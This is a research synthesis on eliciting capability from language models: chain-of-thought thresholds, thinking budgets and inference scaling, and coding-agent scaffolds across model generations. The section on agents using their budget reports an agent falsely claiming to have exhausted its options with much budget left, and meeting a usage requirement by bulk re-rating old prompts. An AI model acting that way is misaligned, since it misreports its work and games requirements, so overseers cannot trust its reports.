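A similar pattern appears with light fine-tuning. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the performance that developers usually get from expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models gained little or got worse. These smaller models did learn something from the examples, since they got better at predicting unseen reasoning text, but this did not help them solve problems.

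The large model may have improved simply because it had more parameters to adjust. To test this, the researchers used a rank-1 LoRA, a tiny add-on that leaves the original parameters unchanged. With 0.03% as many trainable parameters, the 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially. Ward, Riechers and Shai also trained a rank-1 add-on for this model and recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. Such small changes are unlikely to teach a model mathematics from scratch. They probably draw on abilities the large model already had, as the fine-tuning paper suggests.

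The small models may have had abilities that more examples would have drawn out. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on a larger model's solutions to competitive programming problems. As the training data increased, performance fell and then rose steeply. Twenty-nine examples may have left the smaller Qwen models in a similar dip, although the two studies used different tasks.

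### Thresholds can move

DeepSeek used far more data for small models. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), the company trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 worked solutions from R1. *Large Language Models to Diffusion Finetuning* (2025) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version and found it beat the ordinary Qwen model of that size at maths. With the right data, small models can learn to benefit from writing out their reasoning.

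*Does Reasoning Require Scale?* gives a more striking example from AIME, a mathematics competition. MobileLLM-R1, which has 950 million parameters and special training in reasoning, scored 15.5%. Two larger general-purpose models, with 1.48 and 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.6% and 0.3%. The article describes the comparison as unfair to the general-purpose models, but the unfairness is useful here because it shows how a forecast based on parameter count alone would have put the three models in the wrong order.

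Training with little compute doesn't always have this effect. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) applied a small amount of reinforcement learning to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. General instruction-tuned models improved when the add-on being trained was large enough, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, already specialised for maths, collapsed. Models of the same size can respond in opposite ways, depending on their earlier training.

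The threshold for prompting may have fallen too. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) tested step-by-step prompting on tasks with detailed instructions. The prompting lowered all eleven reported scores for Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters. Results for the 7-billion version were mixed, but one score rose from 43.5 to 61.8. Step-by-step prompting thus started to help at a size where it had made the GPT-3 and PaLM models of 2022 worse at GSM8K. These tasks were not maths problems, so the results don't directly update the 2022 threshold.

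In the same paper, by contrast, training the models to reason helped the smaller model more, perhaps because it had started so far behind. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on every score, including one that rose from 17.5 to 44.8, while the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on more scores than it improved on.

Thresholds also depend on the task. In the 2022 experiments, chain of thought slightly lowered the GSM8K score of PaLM with 8 billion parameters, but raised its score at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible by 20 points. Thresholds may also depend on how hard researchers look for a good prompt. LaMDA's largest model scored anywhere from 11.1% to 17.6% on GSM8K, depending on who wrote the worked examples and how concise they were. Wei and colleagues ran these checks only on the large model. The published threshold is for a fixed technique, and a prompt designed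 for small models might lower it.

### Thresholds and pass-or-fail scoring

Some of the apparent suddenness may come from pass-or-fail scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied this argument to addition problems in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Quanta Magazine reported that they found larger models got steadily more of the digits right. Exact-match scoring had hidden that progress because it gives credit only if every digit is right.

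This weakens the case for a sharp threshold. A technique may help small models too little to show up when their scores with and without it are both near zero. However, coarse scoring does not easily explain why chain of thought made small models worse. If a technique made correct answers more likely on every problem, the expected exact-match score would rise too, if only slightly. But GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters scored lower with chain of thought on all five maths tests. Some of these losses may have occurred because the model did not state a readable answer, which better instructions might fix.

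Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered the scoring problem in their survey. On six tasks where small models seemed to make no progress, they found that the models assigned higher probability to the correct answers as model size increased. But they noted that thresholds also appear in classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category rather than get a long answer exactly right.

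*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps in performance remain under a different metric. It also criticises one statistical test for emergence, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fail it despite the obvious jump at the end.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* ties the threshold to pretraining loss instead of model size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at intervals during training. On GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts, performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Performance on three other tests, including a Chinese version of GSM8K, began to improve at the same loss. Training on more data also lowers the loss, so a smaller model can in principle reach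 the threshold if it is trained for longer. The researchers did not test GSM8K without chain of thought, so their results show when the prompted model begins to succeed but not how much the prompting helps. One of the two continuous measures they tried on the multiple-choice tests improved before the threshold, although they argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the model was getting better at the task.

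Luck in training can also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained small models on addition, changing only the random starting conditions. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even with a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, an experiment with one model per size could misplace the threshold.

Researchers also disagree about what emerges in larger models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). On this account, much of what looks like a new ability in larger models is a better response to prompting. Many of the classic emergence results would then be evidence about elicitation, because researchers usually put solved examples in the prompt in those experiments.

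### What happens above the threshold

A threshold shows only that the gain starts near or below zero and later becomes positive. The gain may then keep growing, level off or shrink. In the 2022 data, for example, it shrinks on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems that are easier than those in GSM8K.

| PaLM size | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of failures removed |
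|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.2% | 15.8% | 11.6 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 62 billion | 7.3% | 73.7% | 66.4 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 540 billion | 42.2% | 94.7% | 52.5 | 3.2 | 91% |

The gain rises sharply and then falls, both in percentage points and in log-odds. It falls because the largest model could already solve many of the problems without writing out its reasoning. Only the share of failures removed keeps rising. On GSM8K, with the same prompt and the same three models, the gain was still growing at 540 billion parameters. The two tests differ mostly in difficulty, and using the results of either one to predict the other would have led to the wrong conclusion.

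Three models are too few to establish the shape of either curve, but they are enough to rule out some forecasts. On MultiArith, the gain grew between the two smaller PaLM models, but it could not have kept growing. Even a constant gain of 66 points would have required the largest model to score 109%.

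## Step-by-step prompting and thinking budgets across model generations

In 2022, researchers had to ask a model to write out its reasoning. Many later models do it unasked because developers trained them on worked solutions. The instruction has hardly changed, so it is a good test of how the gain from a fixed technique changes as models improve.

### What the instruction still adds

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of similar size on GSM8K, the school maths problems from the 2022 experiments. The researchers gave each model the problem alone and, in a separate test, started its reply with "Let's think step by step". They also tried giving it up to 16 solved examples, much as in 2022.

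| Model | Problem only | "Step by step" | Best with solved examples | Gain from the sentence | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 points | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 2.3 points | 0.25 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 2.3 points | 0.18 |

The solved examples in this table come from the dataset. Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, gained most from the step-by-step instruction. Given only a problem about diluted orange drink, it stated a wrong answer, reached the right number partway through its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. Mathstral, which its developer tuned for maths, worked through the same problem in order without being told to.

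High starting scores explain only part of the difference. The sentence removed 43% of Llama's failures but 20% of Qwen's and 14% of Mathstral's, so the two stronger models gained less by this measure too. The solved examples did worse than the sentence, raising Llama's score by 13 points and lowering Mathstral's by almost 10. Pushkin and colleagues think that copying someone else's style and answer format distracts a model that already has its own way of reasoning. All three models date from 2024, so the table reflects differences in training more than the passage of time.

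Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared model generations in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, and they measured how adding solved examples changed performance. The examples clearly helped two older models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and the original Qwen, but did not help Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, a newer model less than a quarter of the size.

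Some of the apparent benefit of examples was a scoring error. The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, but common evaluation software took the last number in the reply instead. Solved examples led models to end their replies in a form the software could read, which looked like better reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, recent models did at least as well without examples in most settings. Replacing half the text in the examples with "XXX" also made little difference to most scores.

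The researchers then ran a small search for better examples, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally beat the traditional examples. On MATH, a harder set of problems, six of them raised the largest Qwen2.5 model's score slightly above its score without examples, but in most other settings they were no better than using no examples. Each result comes from a single deterministic run, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

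*To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that step-by-step prompting produced large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam covering many subjects, writing out the reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign, so stronger models had little gain to lose on general-knowledge questions.

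### How training absorbs a prompt

Developers build a prompt's effect into the next model by training it on examples of the behaviour the prompt produces, or by rewarding that behaviour during reinforcement learning. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces this history for step-by-step reasoning. Galactica, a science model whose training text included a marked section for working, came after the prompts of 2022. OpenAI later trained o1-preview to spend more time thinking before it replied, and DeepSeek rewarded R1 for placing its thinking between special markers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the model size needed for chain of thought has been falling as developers fine-tune models for it.

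A simple equation shows why the gain from the prompt can vanish while the behaviour remains essential. Let r be the share of problems on which the model writes out its working unprompted. Let a be its accuracy with working and b its accuracy without. If the prompt always produces working, and prompted working is as good as the unprompted kind, then

unprompted score = ra + (1 − r)b,

gain from the prompt = (1 − r)(a − b).

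The value of the behaviour itself is a − b. As training raises r towards 1, the gain from the prompt shrinks towards zero, even if a − b is growing. The figures below are invented.

| Generation | Writes working unprompted | Accuracy without working | Accuracy with working | Gain from the prompt | Value of the working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 40 points |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 80% | 10 points | 50 points |
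| Third | 100% | 40% | 95% | 0 points | 55 points |

Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning would show that it still matters, as it did for the DeepSeek models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments. Someone who tests only changes to the prompt will wrongly conclude that the reasoning no longer matters.

The equation also distinguishes absorption from a ceiling. At a ceiling, the gain shrinks because a can't rise any further, whereas under absorption it shrinks because r has risen, which can happen on tasks the model still often fails. However, the equation can't produce a negative gain when step-by-step working helps, so it doesn't cover cases such as Mathstral's, where the imposed style was worse than the model's own.

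Pushkin and colleagues expect that models left to answer freely will eventually outperform those given human-written prompts such as "Let's think step by step". In their own tests, however, that sentence still added about 2 points to the scores of both stronger models. Their results also show how the choice of baseline can exaggerate gains. Mathstral's official GSM8K score, measured with solved examples in the prompt, was 77.1%, but it scored 83.8% in their test when given only the problem. A new scaffold that brought Mathstral to 84% would appear to add about 7 points if compared with the official score, though it would improve on the problem-only score by just 0.2 points.

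### Recent models that still respond

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on more recent models. The researchers gave thirteen models written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages, with questions at six levels of difficulty, and compared a direct prompt with a step-by-step prompt. At the fourth level, the model had to work out directions from a different viewpoint. At the sixth, it had to write out the whole scene as structured data, listing the objects and what contained what. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for some of the models in English.

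| Model | Viewpoint questions | Structured description |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +32.4 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | +23.8 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.2 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +3.6 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −14.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15.6 | +1.1 |

Of the twelve models with reported changes, eight improved on the viewpoint questions and eight got worse on the structured description. Some of the losses came from formatting errors. The task required answers in a data format called JSON, and the software rejected invalid JSON, which models produced more often when they wrote out their reasoning first. Mistral-7B's valid output fell from 70.4% to 7.3% under the step-by-step prompt. This drop is little evidence of whether reasoning helped the model understand the scene.

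The viewpoint gains neither rise nor fall consistently with model strength. Two of the newest models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash, gained most, but this may not be evidence against absorption, because the comparison differs from the one on GSM8K. Pushkin and colleagues gave the model a problem without telling it how to answer, so their baseline included any reasoning it did unprompted. Pan and colleagues compared a step-by-step prompt with a direct one. If the direct prompt discourages reasoning, r is close to zero in the baseline, and the difference measures how much reasoning helps rather than how much asking for it helps. Pan and colleagues also left models' native long-reasoning modes to future work.

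Other kinds of prompting can still help recent models when the original prompt is poorly arranged. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) tested models on identifying a laboratory protocol, using a prompt that put the background material before the task. Asking the model to reflect on its answer raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 9 correct out of 10, Gemini 3.1 from 3 to 10, and ChatGPT-5.4 from 1 to 3. In another test, stating the task first raised the score from 0 to 10. These look like what METR calls spurious failures, which a small change can fix. Ten trials of a single task can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that every prompting gain has shrunk as the gain from "Let's think step by step" has.

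### Room to think

Telling a model to reason at length achieves nothing if the software stops it after 50 tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes the effect of a token limit, g, on accuracy as

accuracy at limit g = p_max × φ(g).

Here p_max is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited tokens, and φ(g) is the fraction of p_max it reaches at token limit g. The measured φ followed an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the limit was shorter than a solution needed, rising sharply around that length, and then levelling off. A stronger model can have a higher p_max, a curve that rises at a lower limit, or both. A new model that solves the same problems in half the tokens will gain less from a higher limit, even though it is better.

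Agents that use tools over many turns can benefit from far more tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, reports that the overall success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, and explains this through the S-shaped curves of individual tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that need 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. Each tenfold increase in the budget then lets the agent solve another quarter of the tasks, although extra tokens help with any single task only around the budget that task needs.

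The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that agents need more tokens for security and software tasks that take a skilled person longer. The relationship fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and often only the newest models could have finished those tasks.

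### Do newer models gain more from a larger budget?

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, reports the most controlled test. The researchers ran three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold and prompts for all six. They raised the token limits, had the scaffold summarise earlier turns when the conversation grew too long, and let models submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it was told whether each submission was correct.

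The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that evaluators usually allow to the study's limit. The last column, calculated from these figures, puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | New budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
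| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large produced almost no gain. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can search, use tools and check its own work, and help little when the answer depends on knowledge it doesn't have.

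On all of these benchmarks except HealthBench, newer models improved faster with each increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones generally kept improving, but this result is based on only 12 problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets on most of the benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence of a growing gain, since they might have scored higher by the same amount at every budget.

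AISI's security tests show a clearer trend, with newer models gaining more than older ones from larger token budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the testing company Irregular, larger budgets substantially raised the success of both older and newer models on a set of private tasks. Models from November 2025 kept improving up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average. AISI used the same type of scaffold for the models it compared, but could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. It also cautions that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

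The later AISI work converts such results into time horizons, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and lifted the horizon of models at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The gain was therefore about 3 hours in the first case and 12 in the second, but the ratio was only slightly higher, at 7 rather than 6. Across the past year's models, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which means the gain has been growing as a ratio as well as in hours. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

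The results behind these averages vary considerably by task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Long runs, repeated attempts and diminishing returns

McFadyen and colleagues found that on all five benchmarks, newer models generally benefited less from splitting a budget across several attempts. They compared a single attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts sharing it, counting the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 6 on TerminalBench. The newer model benefited less in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of models on TerminalBench, and in 10 of 15 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the trend was weakest. Several of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

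Repeated submission within one attempt helped newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, where their first submission was more often correct, but slightly more on HealthBench. The scoring was generous because it gave credit if any submission was correct, even when the model received no feedback and later submitted a different answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores.

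The advantage of long runs has limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. Ten independent attempts are ten times as likely as a single further attempt to include the best solution, so making fresh attempts adds 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents beat that rate at small budgets, but in the combined results all had fallen below it by the largest budgets, where fresh attempts would have been a better use of additional tokens.

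A similar slowdown appeared when agents had to train other models. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) measured the trained models' scores as the agents spent tokens. On HumanEval, a coding test, the first half of the token budget raised the score by 51.8 points and the second half by 9.8. On harder tasks, agents used the extra tokens to refine their original strategy rather than find a better one.

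Task difficulty may explain much of the conflict between these results. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared models with different amounts of training. Larger models gained more per token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models gained more on easier ones. Performance levelled off in every release period. Making up for ten times less training compute took roughly 25 times more compute at inference. The effect of difficulty resembles the 2022 MultiArith results, where the gain moved to harder problems once the largest model could do the easy ones unaided.

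On long tasks where the model can check its work, the gain from one longer run has probably grown with recent generations. The gain from many short attempts has shrunk, and on knowledge questions there was little gain to begin with. Most of this evidence covers about a year of releases from two companies. It is enough to plan for the next model to gain more from a larger budget on hard agent tasks, but not to assume the trend will continue for several more years.

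### Getting an agent to use its budget

An agent may stop long before its budget runs out. A June 2026 case study examined this on optimisation tasks, in which the agent repeatedly tries to raise a score. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write poems that a hidden judge would like. The agent could learn the judge's taste only by requesting ratings, and it had a fixed number of them. When given more ratings, it used more in total but a smaller share of those available.

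A combination of prompting and scaffolding roughly doubled the score at every budget. The most effective sentence in the prompt told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. With it, the agent gained more from each rating without using more ratings, though it used about 1.3 times as many tokens. The scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted an answer, passing on the files and a summary of the work so far. This made runs with an allowance of 10,000 ratings last much longer.

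Cruder ways of making the agent work harder failed. When the scaffold told it to work harder after each submission, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs to have exhausted its options, with more than half its budget left on average. When the agent learned that it had to use 95% of its ratings before the final evaluation, it used them up by re-rating old prompts in large batches. A budget is only an upper limit, so an evaluator who raises it without checking how much the agent uses may wrongly conclude that a larger budget doesn't help.

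Nearly all the experiments used one model, and they covered one kind of task with five hidden judges. The learnability sentence also raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with 1,000 ratings, but the researchers did not compare weaker and stronger models, so the study can't show whether such gains grow as models get stronger. The sentence also gave the agent a fact about the task as well as encouragement, and someone facing a new problem may not know whether a near-perfect solution exists. Still, Opus 4.6 reached only half of its attainable score under the default setup, so prompting remained useful even though the model reasons without being asked.

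### Why prompting and budget gains need separate accounts

Gains from prompts and gains from larger budgets are both elicitation, and someone estimating what a determined user could achieve needs to count both. Adding them together from separate experiments can go badly wrong, because each may depend on the other. Suppose an agent has these success rates (the figures are invented):

| | Small budget | Large budget |
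|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 20% | 24% |
| Prompt that encourages persistence | 25% | 50% |

From the starting point, the prompt alone adds 5 points and the budget alone adds 4, so the expected total is 9, but together they add 30. There is no correct way to divide the 30 points between them, because the prompt's share is 5 if the analyst changes it first and 26 if the analyst changes it second.

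A larger budget also requires more computation on every run, and the amount needed for each further gain rises steeply. On AISI's security tests, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. An instruction to think step by step usually makes replies longer, so in a comparison without a token limit, some of the gain attributed to the instruction comes from the extra computation.

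Measuring the two gains separately also matters when comparing model generations. The gain from the step-by-step instruction has fallen on school maths, while the gain from a longer run has risen on hard agent tasks. An analyst who adds the two could report growth, decline or no change, depending on the benchmark's mix of tasks and each model's budget. Testing every model in all four cells of the table would show which gain had changed.

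## Coding agents: simple and complex scaffolds across weaker and stronger models

Programming is well suited to comparing scaffolds because hidden tests can show whether an agent's work succeeded, and many teams run the same models in different scaffolds. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each of ten models in a simple and a complex scaffold on all three benchmarks. In their tests, the complex scaffold's advantage shrank with stronger models on one benchmark and grew on the other two.

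### Two scaffolds and three kinds of work

The simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. The model reads, edits and tests code by writing commands, usually one per step. SWE-bench, the project behind several coding benchmarks, describes mini-SWE-agent as 100 lines of Python. The complex scaffold, OpenCode, is a finished product for programmers. It adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, manages the text that goes into each call to the model, and lets the model make several tool calls in one step.

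Hu and colleagues chose five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models and ranked the models within each family by a separate index of coding ability, so a lucky run with mini-SWE-agent couldn't change a model's rank.

| Benchmark | The agent's job | Tasks used | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix a reported issue in an existing project | 300 of 731 | 250 |
| ProgramBench | Write a whole program that behaves like an existing one | 70 of 200 | 300 |
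| GitTaskBench | Use an existing code repository to complete an open-ended task | All 54 | 250 |

The researchers ran every model in non-thinking mode, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length. Longer reasoning might replace some of OpenCode's help, or it might let models use OpenCode better. DeepSeek-R1 may have reasoned anyway, since with mini-SWE-agent it wrote about 17 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 in a similar number of steps.

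### Issue repair: a shrinking lead

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed gradually across the Qwen family, from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. It narrowed even though the stronger models used OpenCode's tools more, with the number of tool calls rising from 40 to 72 while runs stayed at 36 to 38 steps on average. For the small gain that remained, Qwen3.7-Max read twice as many tokens per task in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent.

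The pattern was different for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 little, helped the mid-range models more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the weakest model couldn't use a complex scaffold reliably and that the strongest hardly needed one. The logs fit the first half of this explanation, because R1 made only 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent. For V4-Pro, OpenCode mostly reduced cost, because the model read 37% fewer tokens.

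These differences amount to very few tasks. On 300 tasks, a lead of 6 points is 18 tasks, a lead of 2.67 points is eight, and V4-Pro's lead is two. If the two scaffolds gave different results on 45 of the 300 tasks for each model, chance alone would typically shift each lead by about seven tasks in either direction, and could easily explain a fall from 18 to eight. The gradual narrowing across five Qwen models is better evidence than the two endpoints.

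### Larger projects: a growing lead

ProgramBench gives the agent a working program that it can run and asks it to write its own version from scratch. Only the latest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode, and it did not help the weaker models more. On GitTaskBench, OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and at DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models, but the benchmark has 54 tasks, so a single success moves the score by almost 2 points.

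Hu and colleagues later ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench programs. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. The same scaffold added 7.3 points to V4-Pro's score on writing programs, compared with 0.6 points on repairing issues.

Part of the growth may come from the step limit, which the researchers cut from ProgramBench's usual 1,000 to 300 to save money. OpenCode can fit several tool calls into a step, and stronger models do this more. On issue repair, Qwen3-Max made 1.1 calls per step in OpenCode and Qwen3.7-Max made 1.9. The same step limit therefore allows more tool calls in OpenCode, and this advantage grows with the model's strength. It matters most on long tasks such as ProgramBench's. Repeating the comparison with 1,000 steps would show how much of OpenCode's lead remains.

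### Compensating and amplifying

Hu and colleagues conclude that complex scaffolds mainly compensate for weaker models on issue repair, but tend to help stronger models more on larger projects. They attribute the difference to the kind of work involved. Repairing an issue follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes functions in a few files, so a strong model can manage with a command line. A ProgramBench program can run to tens of thousands of lines, and GitTaskBench requires the agent to plan its own approach to a loosely defined task, so only a strong model gets far enough to benefit from better tools.

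OpenCode was the same scaffold throughout, so whether a scaffold is "compensating" or "amplifying" depends on the model and task. Both patterns may be parts of one curve, in which the gain from a scaffold rises and then falls as models get stronger. DeepSeek's results on issue repair look like this, and the ProgramBench results could be the rising part of a similar curve on harder work. If so, OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench will shrink once models can write these programs with a command line alone. The sample of 70 programs had 20 easy, 21 medium and 29 hard ones, so an early test is whether the strongest models' gain from OpenCode is already shrinking on the easy ones.

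### What each part of a scaffold adds

Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran each version on the full ProgramBench set to find out where the gains came from. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, where they reported it.

| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
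| A task list that the model keeps up to date | Small gain | Small gain |
| Written procedures that the model can load when needed | Gain | Larger gain |
| Compression of earlier text | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

A subagent is a fresh run of the model that does part of the job and reports back. The general subagents had ordinary software development roles, such as designing the architecture or writing tests. The task-specific ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the submission. Both kinds made the agent use many more tools, but only the task-specific ones raised the score. These were well suited to ProgramBench, so they might help less elsewhere.

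Better exploration seems to explain much of the improvement. Some mini-SWE-agent runs wasted their budget trying out the original program, while others barely tried it. On jq, a data-processing tool, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, the agent ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On calcurse, a calendar program, mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times and passed 62% of the tests, while the agent with all the parts ran it 45 times and passed 75%.

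Compressing the text the model had to read cut input tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues think compression removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. The runs also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so the agents may instead have stopped too early. The combined version scored highest even though it contained both harmful parts. The researchers report no version with only the helpful parts, which might have done better.

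The combined version recovered about 85% of OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers a similar intuition that the first few tools raise success quickly and later additions mostly improve safety and convenience. Neither study shows how the value of each part changes with model strength. Hu and colleagues tested the parts only on the strongest model in each family, and those two models had similar scores.

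### Is the shrinkage only a ceiling effect?

For an earlier generation of models, Hu and colleagues took scores from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issue-repair tasks. The table shows how much higher three scaffolds scored than mini-SWE-agent with successive Claude models. Hu and colleagues use "Tools" for a scaffold that Guo and colleagues describe as a repair loop with shell and editing tools. The log-odds are calculated from the scores.

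| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent's score | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Lead of SWE-agent | 9.60 points; 0.39 log-odds | 4.07 points; 0.18 | – |
| Lead of OpenHands | 13.60 points; 0.57 log-odds | 5.47 points; 0.25 | – |
| Lead of Tools | 10.40 points; 0.43 log-odds | 7.47 points; 0.35 | 5.60 points; 0.27 |

The leads shrank with stronger models in both points and log-odds. Less room for improvement doesn't fully explain this, because it alone would have left the log-odds gain roughly constant. With a constant log-odds gain, OpenHands would have led by almost 12 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, more than twice its actual lead.

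However, much of the fall in OpenHands' lead comes from a difference in budget. In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, Wang (2025) reports that OpenHands solved 60.6% of the tasks with one attempt each, and 66.4% with five attempts from which a specially trained model picked the best. The lead of 13.60 points uses the five-attempt score. With one attempt, the lead over mini-SWE-agent was 7.8 points, which is 0.32 log-odds, or 17% of mini-SWE-agent's failures. The corresponding figures for Claude 4 Sonnet are 5.47 points, 0.25 log-odds and 16%. If the Claude 4 Sonnet entry also used a single attempt, the lead barely shrank as a share of failures.

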